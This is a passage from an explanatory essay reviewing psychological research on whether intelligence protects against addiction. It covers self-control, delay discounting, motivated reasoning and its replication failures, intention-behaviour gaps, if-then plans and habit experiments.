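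The same questionnaire has a separate impulsiveness scale, which covers trouble controlling urges and had a correlation of −0.02 with intelligence. Anglim and colleagues also found little evidence of a curved relationship between intelligence and conscientiousness, so there is no sign that conscientiousness rises or falls sharply among the very intelligent.

One explanation they discuss is compensation. Pupils who find schoolwork hard have to work longer for the same grade and may become diligent, while able pupils get by without much effort. If so, intelligence could help people control themselves but also give them less practice at it, and the two effects would cancel out. Men with high test scores in the Scandinavian records had fewer addictions, but whether or not this explanation is right, they are unlikely to have been more conscientious than other men. If intelligence did protect them,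 it must have done so by some means other than making them more conscientious.

### Patience with money

Patience may be one way that intelligence protects people. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, pooled 24 studies and found that more intelligent people were less inclined to choose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one (*r* = −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting). The type of intelligence test made no difference. The link was weaker when payment depended on chance, for example when researchers paid out on one choice drawn at random, than when the payoffs were all imaginary or all real.

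Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020), in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, doubted that this result applied to people in general. More than half of the studies were of children. Three studies avoided special groups, such as drug users or psychiatric patients, and only one of those had found a significant link. They therefore used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-mapping study that had tested 1,206 healthy adults aged 22 to 37.

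Participants chose between an imaginary sum today and a larger one later, for instance $100 today or $200 in a month. The amount offered today then fell to $50 if they had taken the $100, or rose to $150 if they had chosen to wait. After five choices, the researchers could estimate what the delayed $200 was worth to that person now. They repeated this for delays of up to ten years and for a reward of $40,000.

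Patience correlated with general intelligence at 0.21 for the smaller reward and 0.25 for the larger. Shamosh and Gray had found almost the same correlation, so the worry about children and special groups turned out not to matter much.

Yeh and colleagues nonetheless argue that discounting is more than a sign of poor cognitive ability. After they controlled for income and education, only 4 of the 11 mental tests still correlated significantly with patience for both rewards, and all of these correlations were below 0.20. The four were two language tests, a test of judging the angles of lines, and a standard test of fluid intelligence. A fifth test, of working memory, was significant for both rewards only before these controls. But the four that remained significant were also the best measures of general intelligence in the set, as one would expect if general intelligence were what mattered.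 Controlling for education may also remove part of the effect of intelligence itself, as with the adjustment for status among the Vietnam-era veterans.

| Measure | Evidence | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastination (Steel) | 14 samples | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness (Anglim and colleagues) | 214 samples | −0.02 |
| Self-discipline (Anglim and colleagues) | 33 samples | −0.04 |
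| Impulsiveness (Anglim and colleagues) | 31 samples | −0.02 |
| Industriousness (Erceg and colleagues) | 477 people | −0.06 |
| Patience with money (Shamosh and Gray) | 24 studies | 0.23 |
| Patience with $200 (Yeh and colleagues) | 1,206 people | 0.21 |
| Patience with $40,000 (Yeh and colleagues) | 1,206 people | 0.25 |

Even if this greater patience is real, it can't account for much protection against addiction. People dependent on alcohol differ from others in discounting by about half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.24. If intelligence affected drinking only through patience, its correlation with dependence would be about 0.23 × 0.24, or less than 0.06. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting* (Basile and Toplak, 2015) also found that university students who waited for larger rewards tended to be more intelligent, but that these choices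 had only modest links with substance use and gambling.

### Self-control or calculation?

A choice between sums of money is an odd test of temptation, because money can't be consumed on the spot like a drink or a cigarette. Someone who takes $100 today will probably spend it over the following weeks. The choice also partly tests arithmetic. Turning down $20,000 today for $40,000 in three years means earning about 26% a year, far more than any savings account pays. A person who works this out will wait, and that could include a heavy drinker who is good at arithmetic.

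Careless answers could also make less able people look impatient. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) pooled 30 studies of gambles and concluded that people with lower ability make more mistakes but do not like risk more. Many of the tasks count random answers as a taste for risk.

The same thing could happen with delayed rewards. Suppose a person prefers to wait on 16 questions out of 20 but answers a quarter of them at random. On average, they will choose to wait on 14.5. An equally careless person who prefers to wait on just 4 will choose to wait on 5.5 and look more patient than they are. Random answers therefore push everyone's scores towards the middle. They create a false link between intelligence and patience only if most people prefer to wait on most of the questions, which depends on the sums offered. Carelessness may therefore explain the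 link in some studies but not in others.

Brain scans fit the idea that people are comparing options more than holding back an urge. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008), in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, scanned 103 adults during a working memory task. Activity in a region at the very front of the brain, which helps people combine different kinds of information, partly accounted for the link between intelligence and patience. Working memory scores explained nothing about patience that general intelligence didn't already explain. The sample was small for a study of individual differences.

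A test of inhibition in the Connectome data supports the same conclusion. Participants had to say which way an arrow was pointing while ignoring the arrows around it. Their scores were practically unrelated to their patience with money (correlations of 0.02 and 0.04), so the ability to suppress a distraction does not seem to explain why people wait for $200.

### Why tasks and questionnaires disagree

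Psychologists measure self-control with both discounting tasks and conscientiousness questionnaires, yet the two were unrelated in the Connectome data (a correlation of −0.03). Yeh and colleagues cite another large study in which discounting and questionnaire impulsiveness correlated at only 0.10.

The main reason is probably that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. A task measures how well a person does for a few minutes in a quiet room, with clear instructions and nothing tempting nearby. An intelligence test does the same, which helps explain why intelligent people do well on many such tasks. A questionnaire covers how a person usually behaves over months, including when they are tired, bored or with friends who drink. Someone can be very good at concentrating when a researcher asks them to but seldom do it at home.

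People with good self-control may also rely less on resisting impulses than the name implies. In *Taking Stock of Self-Control*, De Ridder, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2012) pooled 102 studies of questionnaire scores and behaviour. Scores on the main self-control questionnaire were more strongly linked to automatic behaviour than to deliberate behaviour. They give the example of a woman who at first needs a lot of willpower to go running after work, but much less once it is part of her day. If self-control consists largely of forming good habits, a one-off laboratory task will miss most of it.

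Questionnaires also have faults. De Ridder and colleagues found that self-control scores were more strongly linked to what people imagined they would do than to what they actually did, so the scores partly reflect how people like to see themselves. Answers also depend on whom people compare themselves with. A medical student who works fifty hours a week may call herself lazy because her friends work sixty. If intelligent people tend to have hard-working friends and colleagues, their answers would make them seem less disciplined than they are, which could hide a real benefit of intelligence.

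Some evidence suggests that the distortion isn't large. Steel reports that the correlation between conscientiousness and procrastination was virtually the same whether people rated their own conscientiousness or others rated it for them. But friends and relatives may judge by the same standard as the person they are rating.

### The trouble with student samples

Most of Steel's studies used university students, who differ less in intelligence than people in general, and a narrow range makes any correlation smaller. His figures for age show how much this can matter. Older participants procrastinated slightly less (a correlation of −0.15), but most participants were about the same age. When he corrected for that, the correlation became −0.48.

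A similar correction would only slightly raise the correlation between intelligence and procrastination. If students' IQs had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the 0.03 that Steel found would rise to about 0.045 after correction. With the same narrower spread, a correlation of 0.30 in the population would shrink to about 0.21 among students, which researchers could still detect easily.

Selection can distort results more than this, because universities choose people partly for their grades, which depend on both ability and effort. Among 100 school-leavers, for example, 25 might be bright and diligent, 25 only bright, 25 only diligent and 25 neither, so that intelligence and diligence are unrelated. If a university admits everyone except the last group, half of its bright students are diligent, compared with all of its other students. Bright people would then seem lazier than others,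 although they aren't in the population. Selection could also hide a real tendency for intelligent people to be more diligent.

The results for teenagers help check for selection effects, because schools take nearly everyone. In 20 samples with an average age under 18, Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between intelligence and conscientiousness, compared with −0.03 in samples aged 18 to 59. The difference is in the direction that selection would produce, but it is tiny. Anglim and colleagues did not correct for narrow ranges of scores, partly because studies rarely report the information needed to do so. They think the effect is likely to be small.

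The Connectome project excluded people with a significant history of substance abuse or psychiatric disorder, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in addiction. The link between intelligence and patience could be different in those people.

### Self-control compared with intelligence

In 2005, Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman compared how well self-discipline and IQ predicted the grades and study habits of 164 American pupils in their early teens. Self-discipline explained more than twice as much of the variation in final grades as IQ did, and it better predicted how early in the day pupils started their homework. But the pupils attended a selective school, which would have narrowed the range of IQs and made IQ look less important. Teachers also supplied some of the self-discipline ratings, and pupils' grades may have influenced those ratings.

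A longer study avoids the problem of grades. A team led by Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt followed the Dunedin cohort, which also supplied the New Zealand gambling data, to age 32. The researchers assessed the children's self-control during their first ten years, according to the Dunedin Study, and gave them Wechsler intelligence tests, according to the review *Early Child Development Assessments*. Duke University's *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011) reports that children with better self-control grew up to be healthier and richer and were less likely to have a criminal conviction, whatever their IQ or social class. They were also less likely to be dependent on alcohol or drugs.

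*Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* found a correlation of 0.41 between self-control and intelligence at about age 10 in a British cohort, so the apparent effects of childhood self-control could partly be due to intelligence. Adjusting for IQ might not remove all of intelligence's influence, because the tests are imperfect, but what remains should be small. Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of 0.3 with some adult outcome, that self-control has no effect on it, and that the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9. With the British correlation of 0.41, self-control would still appear to have an effect of only about 0.02 after adjustment. Other differences between the children, such as their health or their parents' behaviour, are a more plausible source of error.

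The Dunedin result shows that self-control matters among children with similar IQs, but IQ could also matter among children with similar self-control. Slutske and colleagues' gambling results fit this, since poor self-control and low intelligence were about equally good predictors.

The British figure of 0.41 is much higher than the near-zero correlation in adults. The difference may depend on who rates self-control, since studies of younger children usually rely on teachers or parents. A bright child finds it easier to follow a lesson and so looks attentive, even if the same child can't resist sweets at home. Age may be a weaker explanation, because the teenagers in Anglim and colleagues' samples, who described themselves, already showed almost no link between intelligence and self-control.

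Conscientiousness and intelligence both seem to affect smoking. Another British cohort study, *Childhood conscientiousness predicts the social gradient of smoking in adulthood*, found that conscientious adults were less likely to smoke at 50, even after adjustment for childhood cognitive ability, education and social class at birth. Education was the strongest predictor apart from social class at 50, and intelligence may affect smoking partly through education.

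## Tests of whether able people reason less self-servingly

People often say that clever people are good at fooling themselves because they find better excuses. If Holton is right that temptation usually works by changing a person's judgement, this matters a good deal, because an excuse may cause that change. The saying combines two claims. The first is that ability does not reduce self-serving reasoning, so a clever drinker is as likely as anyone else to judge the evidence on alcohol by whether it suits them. The second is that ability makes such reasoning worse. Psychologists have tested both claims, but mostly on students and political questions rather than on people with a habit they want to stop.

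### Judging evidence by which side it favours

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side or existing opinion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed experiments on this bias and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence.

In one of their own experiments, some participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The statistics were real figures for the Explorer. Participants above the median in intelligence favoured the American car just as much as those below it.

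In another of their studies, smokers were less likely than other students to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept that alcohol is. The researchers found a myside bias on 15 questions, and it was not smaller among the abler students on any of them. The students' narrow range of ability would have weakened any link, but it wouldn't alone reduce a sizeable effect to zero, and several of the correlations in this research were zero.

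Intelligence does help with some closely related problems. If all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people are better at seeing that this conclusion follows, even though they know it is false. The difference is that people are instructed to set aside what they know when solving such puzzles. Stanovich and colleagues think that setting a belief aside takes mental capacity, which intelligent people have more of, but that people must first realise they need to do it.

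The same explanation may apply to other biases. People answer differently when the same facts are worded differently (framing), and a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it (anchoring). According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, both biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the question. Someone who sees two versions side by side gets a hint that the wording shouldn't matter, but a drinker reading a news story about liver disease does not.

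Early work by the psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues gave some support to the stronger claim. More intelligent people came up with more arguments about an issue, but intelligence was much less related to the number of arguments they found against their own position. This suggests that most of the extra arguments were for their own side, which fits the saying about excuses. However, when Toplak and Stanovich later asked students for arguments on both sides of controversial questions, such as whether students should pay the full cost of university, the imbalance between the two sides was unrelated to ability.

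### Seeing bias in other people

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich described several well-known biases to 482 American undergraduates and asked them to rate how prone they and the average student were to each. The gap between the two ratings measures the blind spot, so a student who gives the average student 4 points for anchoring and themselves 3 has a blind spot of 1.

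The researchers also used four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication, which included both ability and dispositions such as need for cognition. All four correlated positively with the blind spot, so students who scored higher were more inclined to think they were less biased than others.

A New Yorker article made this finding famous as evidence that intelligence makes people more biased in general. But *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that according to the paper, most biases are either weaker in more able people or unrelated to ability. In this study, students' performance on tests of bias was mostly unrelated to either their sophistication or their blind spot. So although an able student who claims to be less biased than average could be right, the abler students' extra confidence seems to have had little basis here.

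### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability makes self-serving reasoning worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults with nine word problems. Numeracy is skill at reasoning with numbers together with a disposition to do it carefully, so it is not the same as IQ. Each participant then saw one table of invented results. Some of the tables showed a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

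| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Many more people used the cream than didn't, so the right comparison is between the percentages, and a smaller percentage of users than non-users got better. From the counts alone, the cream looks effective, because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream look harmful when it actually helped.

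The remaining participants saw these numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients. In one version, crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without. The correct answer was that cities with a ban did better, which suits liberals, who mostly favour gun control. Participants had to work out the percentages themselves, and the raw counts can make the ban look harmful, because crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75. In the other version, the headings were swapped, so the correct answer suited conservatives.

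Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Among the top tenth in numeracy, who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, 75% read the skin cream table correctly but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Numeracy helped with the gun table mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. In the researchers' model, people with seven correct answers on the numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the result favoured their side than when it didn't. For people with three correct answers, the gap was 25 points.

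Kahan and colleagues explain this by the effort the calculation takes. Numerate people accept the obvious answer if they like it, but if they dislike it they keep working until they find the flaw. Less numerate people may dislike the obvious answer just as much but be unable to find anything wrong with it. If drinkers treat health statistics in the same way, the clever ones will find the flaws in evidence that they should stop but miss the flaws in evidence that they needn't.

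The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points, so it could have been as small as 4. The estimate also depends on a small number of high scorers. Assuming about half the sample saw a gun table, only about 55 of those people had solved seven or more of the numeracy problems.

### What survived replication

Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, six that did not, and three with mixed results. Kahan has objected to some of these verdicts. In an email published by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), Kahan told one team that it was misleading to report a failed replication. He said their study differed from his in the number of participants and in how widely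 the participants varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is reasonable because a small or uniform sample can easily miss a difference between more and less numerate people.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 adults from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was suitable. Each participant read a table that used Kahan's numbers and covered one of five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their side. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result suited their side.

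For gun control alone, the results leaned the other way. The bias was about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only about 470 people saw each topic, so the combined result is much stronger evidence than any single topic's result.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also did not find the effect when they sorted 1,000 Americans by political identity, but they did find it when they sorted them by their prior beliefs about gun control. Wrong answers were still mistakes, even if it may be sensible to distrust a single table that contradicts a well-founded belief, because participants were asked what the table showed. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested prior beliefs and found that they biased numerate people no more than others.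 Their result is probably more reliable, because Yu and Opfer's participants, who earned a dollar each, got only about half of the answers right and could have done as well by guessing.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that earlier replications support the existence of a bias towards one's own side much more strongly than the claim that numeracy increases it. In their own experiments, people in Britain read a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially, perhaps because people fall back on their beliefs when evidence takes work to understand.

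In *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, McKenna and Dunning (2024) asked people for their reasons as well as their answers. Across three studies with 2,799 participants, people reached the correct conclusion more often when they liked it, but because they had found a convenient reason that happened to support it, not a valid argument. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias. If any convenient reason will do, being able to construct a good one gives a person no particular advantage in self-deception, which would explain why numerical skill makes no difference to the bias.

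Ability may still help once something prompts people to use it. In the study Kahan complained about, more numerate people were better at choosing a correct but unwelcome interpretation when they had to consider competing interpretations before answering. This fits Stanovich and colleagues' idea that intelligent people can set their opinions aside but often don't notice they should.

These experiments support the claim that ability doesn't reduce self-serving bias, but not the claim that ability increases it. Stagnaro and colleagues' more numerate participants were more often right even about unwelcome facts, so ability may still help people judge such facts correctly. A numerate smoker should understand a study of lung cancer better than other smokers do, but may be just as inclined to interpret it in a way that suits them.

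It is unclear how far these findings apply to drinking or smoking. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about gun laws, because one person's opinion won't change them, but could lose friends by disagreeing with their own side. People who are wrong about their own drinking can lose their job or damage their liver, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate. But a heavy drinker would also have to give up more by admitting the truth than a voter who misread a table would.

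### How well people know their own intelligence

People who trust their own judgement because they think they are clever need to be right about how clever they are. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) pooled 115 samples with 36,833 adults and found a correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33) between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their test scores. Estimates correlated more strongly with scores among students than among people in general, and for numerical ability than for general ability. It made no difference whether people rated themselves before or after taking the test.

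If self-rated and measured intelligence correlate at 0.30, about 60 in 100 people who place themselves in the upper half would be there. People who rate their own intelligence one standard deviation above average would have an average IQ of 104.5, and about 38 in 100 of them would score below 100 if both measures follow the usual bell curve.

The correlation can't show whether people overrate themselves. If everyone guessed 20 points too high, it would be exactly the same. What it does show is that feeling clever is weak evidence of being clever, and the research on myside bias suggests that even people who are right about their intelligence have no special protection against wishful reasoning. A drinker who thinks "I'm intelligent enough to know when I have a problem" could be wrong on both counts. (Experiments have also tested whether people are overconfident when they use AI.)

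### Whether clever addicts make better excuses

In The Correspondent's *Why clever people say silly things*, a journalist describes an excuse of this sort. A study had found that drinking was harmful. The journalist, who understood such research from work, read a series of tweets criticising the study and concluded that it was fine to go on drinking. On a second reading, the journalist found only criticism of the study's conclusion, and no suggestion that alcohol was harmless. The journalist blamed the misreading on a wish to keep drinking with friends. Knowing statistics made the criticism easier to follow, and perhaps easier to misuse, but someone who knew none could have ignored the study and kept drinking.

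Little direct evidence shows that addicted people of higher ability rationalise more. The popular claim that they do rests on clinical impression, which may be misleading. A therapist is likely to remember a patient who cited three papers on the benefits of red wine and forget one who said that everybody drinks. The first patient has the better argument, but both may be equally good at persuading themselves. Articulate patients may also voice rationalisations that others keep to themselves.

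To test the claim, researchers would need to measure the intelligence of people who already have an addiction and want to stop, then record what they tell themselves over several months. They could count how often each person decides that tonight is an exception, and check whether abler people do so more often and whether they are then more likely to drink. Judging how clever the excuses are would not be enough, because a weak excuse can still work, and Fieser said his own were only the usual ones.

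## Experiments that separate knowing from doing

Reasoning ability may help a drinker decide to stop, but it protects them only if the decision changes what they do. Correlations between intentions and behaviour can't show how much deciding changes behaviour, because people who intend to exercise, for example, may also have more free time or live near a gym. Psychologists have therefore strengthened people's intentions in randomised experiments and checked whether their behaviour changed.

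### How much behaviour follows a change of mind

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 of these experiments. Each compared people given a treatment that strengthened an intention, such as information about a health risk, with an untreated group. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If we picked one person at random from each group, the treated person would have the stronger intention about 68 times in 100, but would do more of the intended behaviour only about 60 times in 100.

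Even 0.36 may overstate how much changing intentions changes behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025) point out in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* that Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07). Behaviour still changed by 0.20, perhaps because the treatments made people more confident. Comparing the two sets suggests that an extra 0.59 of change in intentions added only 0.16 of change in behaviour. The comparison is rough because the two sets tested different treatments. But intentions do seem to matter, because the experiments that changed them most also tended to change behaviour most (a correlation of 0.57).

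If greater intelligence improved someone's intentions by 0.3 standard deviations, then on these figures their behaviour would improve by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to half as much.

Even more of it would be lost with habits. When people rarely did the behaviour, or did it in changing circumstances, the treatments in Webb and Sheeran's analysis had an effect size of 0.74 on behaviour. When people did it often and in the same setting, which is how habits form, the effect size was 0.22. Most smoking and drinking happens often and in the same setting. Conner and Norman also report that changing people's attitudes did more to get them to start something than to cut down, probably because cutting down is harder.

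Persuasion can still reduce drinking. In a British trial that Conner and Norman describe, some students received messages about binge drinking roughly a month before starting university. Over their first six months there, they reported drinking less and bingeing less often than students who did not receive the messages.

The kind of judgement that changes also matters. Psychologists distinguish between thinking that a behaviour is good or bad for you and expecting to enjoy or dislike it. In one meta-analysis, people's expectations of enjoyment predicted later changes in their behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.13), while their views on whether the behaviour was good for them hardly did (0.05). Intelligence should mainly help people judge whether a behaviour is good for them. A clever smoker may understand the risks of smoking very well and still expect, probably correctly, to enjoy the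 next cigarette.

### Intending to exercise

Researchers can also count how many people fail to do what they intended. A meta-analysis of 25 samples with 29,600 people found that 47.6% of those who intended to be physically active didn't follow through. Of all participants, about 33% intended to exercise and didn't, about 39% intended to and did, 26% neither intended to nor did, and 4% exercised without having intended to. So people rarely exercise without intending to, but only about half of those who intend to exercise do.

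*Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. This correlation is as strong as the one between impulsiveness and procrastination, and much stronger than the one between intelligence and patience, but intention still leaves most of the differences in how much people exercise unexplained.

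Some of this gap may come from poor measurement. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, complain that researchers often ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then record what they did in a single week. Someone who had flu that week is counted as failing to follow through. Intentions also change from day to day. In one study they cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to exercise was within the same person over time rather than between people. Someone who planned on Monday to run on Thursday, but no longer intends to when Thursday comes, isn't acting against their intention by staying home.

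Holton distinguishes giving up a resolution from acting against a judgement one still holds, and giving up appears to be common. Conner and Norman describe a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones. Stable intentions therefore predicted behaviour much better, although even people who had them often failed to follow through.

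Failure can have more mundane causes too. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an experiment in which, after a five-second delay, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do. When the experimenters divided their attention, 24% forgot. People also avoid checking their progress, which Sheeran and Webb call the ostrich problem. Few people track what they eat, for example, perhaps because they would rather not know.

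Mental ability may help people carry out their intentions. In several studies that Sheeran and Webb cite, people who did badly on laboratory tests of self-control were less successful at doing what they intended. One of these tests was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. But these tests measure only a small part of mental ability, and the studies were correlational. Conscientious people were also better at carrying out their intentions, and conscientiousness is almost unrelated to intelligence.

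### If-then plans

If people fail because they forget or miss the moment to act, a more specific plan should help. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if I encounter this situation, then I will do that". Someone who intends to drink less might decide, "If a colleague offers me a second beer, I'll ask for a lemonade." The plan is meant to help the person notice the situation and act without having to work out what to do.

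These plans work well in many experiments. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which the plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. That is nearly twice the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for strengthening intentions. The result is impressive because most of the comparison groups already had the goal and lacked only the plan. A more recent analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated, used the if-then format and rehearsed the plan.

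An if-then plan doesn't take much intelligence to make. It makes the right action more automatic, so the person has less thinking to do when tempted. Some psychologists call these plans "instant habits", according to *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, because they may link a cue to a response without the usual repetition. If that is right, a little foresight can give people some of the advantages of a good habit.

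Strong habits limit how well if-then plans work. Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009), in *Planning to break unwanted habits*, tested the plans on smokers. Smokers with weak or moderate habits cut down after making a plan, but those with strong habits did not. In a laboratory task, participants practised a response and then had to stop using it when the task changed. Making a plan helped, but it helped people with strong habits less.

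Another limit is that many goals require repeated action. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, ran a trial with 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest. Half chose the days and times when they would work out over the next two weeks, and could receive these as calendar invitations. The other half recorded when they had worked out in the previous two weeks. The gym's computer then logged everyone's visits, so the result didn't depend on their memory or honesty.

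The planners came 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 2%. Carrera and colleagues found that the planners had not filled in the form carelessly. They were 21 percentage points more likely to come on days they had planned to than on other days. They also planned more visits than they made. They seem to have predicted fairly well which days suited them, without the plan adding any visits.

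This wasn't a strict test of if-then plans, because people chose a time rather than pairing a cue with a response. It may also be easier to get people to do something once than repeatedly. Carrera and colleagues note that asking people to plan a flu vaccination worked at sites that offered it on a single day but not at those that offered it on several. Someone who misses a workout can go the next day, while a drinker who wants to stop has to succeed every evening.

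### Stale popcorn

In these studies it is hard to know what people wanted when they acted. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, avoided this problem by giving people food they disliked and seeing whether they ate it anyway. The idea comes from experiments in which rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

The researchers recruited 98 people at a campus cinema, supposedly to rate film trailers, and gave each a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. The participants sat well apart and watched trailers for 15 minutes, and the researchers weighed the boxes before and afterwards. Participants also said how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers.

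People with strong popcorn habits disliked stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but in a cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. In a meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate much less when the popcorn was stale.

In a second study, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied, so some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh.

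| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 | −1 | −6 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 | +9 | −13 |

Having to eat with their non-dominant hand made people with strong habits eat less stale popcorn, although it didn't change how much they liked the popcorn. Neal and colleagues think the awkward movement interrupted the habit and gave people a chance to act on what they wanted. An advantage of switching hands to reduce mindless eating is that it doesn't require willpower or persuasion.

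The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. Neither −10 nor +9 differs significantly from zero, but both estimates are uncertain, so people with strong habits may have cared somewhat about freshness. The key tests in the two studies only just passed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.043 and 0.029), and the second study's result was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how much each person liked the popcorn. They also measured habit with a single question about frequency, and people who eat popcorn often may differ from others in ways besides habit.

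Neal and colleagues didn't measure intelligence, but they recruited on a university campus, where people tend to be more intelligent than average, and noticing that popcorn is stale doesn't require high intelligence. The participants knew it was stale and said so when asked. Eating in a different room or with the other hand helped them act on that knowledge.

### Avoiding a shock that can't come

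Eating a few handfuls of bad popcorn is harmless, and nobody in the cinema was trying to stop. Obsessive-compulsive disorder is closer to the behaviour people struggle with, because patients often know that checking the door again is pointless. The neuroscientist Claire Gillan and her colleagues tested whether these patients form habits more easily than other people.

*Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* describes a method borrowed from earlier researchers. Participants have electrodes on both wrists and see pictures on a screen. One picture warns of a shock to the left wrist, another warns of a shock to the right, and a third is safe. Participants can prevent each shock by pressing a foot pedal on the correct side. After they have practised this many times, the experimenter disconnects the electrodes on the left wrist and tells them that this shock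 can no longer happen. The picture that warned of it then appears again, although there is no longer any reason to press the pedal.

*Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014) compared 25 patients with 25 people who didn't have the disorder. After three practice trials with each picture, the two groups did equally well. After another 30, the patients pressed the useless pedal more often than the others. Differences in fear or in how well people understood the task did not seem to explain this. Some patients felt an urge to press even though the wires were off.

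The researchers repeated the test in a brain scanner with 37 patients and 33 other people, reported in *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015). Patients who kept pressing had unusually high activity in the caudate, a region deep in the brain that helps people pursue goals. This suggested a fault in the planning that should have overridden their habits, rather than habits that were simply too strong.

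Results also vary with the task. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual* used a game with money instead of shocks. When they could win money, patients relied on habit more than other people did, especially patients with more severe compulsions. When they could lose money, patients did not differ from other people. The researchers suggest that relief from pain may be a different kind of motive from avoiding a small loss.

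### Do laboratory habits exist?

All of these conclusions depend on the assumption that practice in a laboratory turns an action into a habit. That is well established in rats. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit, Gillan and colleagues tried five times to show it in healthy people. They used the shock task, a version with a loud noise in place of the shock, and a task in which people worked for rewards. They also tried twice to repeat the only published experiment in which more training had made people's behaviour less flexible. People who trained for longer did not find it harder to stop in any of the five experiments.

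To her credit, Gillan helped publish results that cast doubt on her own earlier work. If more practice doesn't produce more habit, pressing a useless pedal isn't good evidence of habit. De Wit and colleagues think the patients' errors may instead reflect weak planning, which fits the brain scans. If so, there is more reason to hope that intelligence helps, since people with higher IQs tend to do better on planning tasks.

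People may have a habit but suppress it when they have time to think. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys in response to symbols for several days, then swapped some of the keys. Participants made few errors when they could take their time, but often pressed the old key when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. A test without time pressure would miss the habit. This may also explain why a knowledgeable person can behave sensibly in a psychologist's office but not at a bar.

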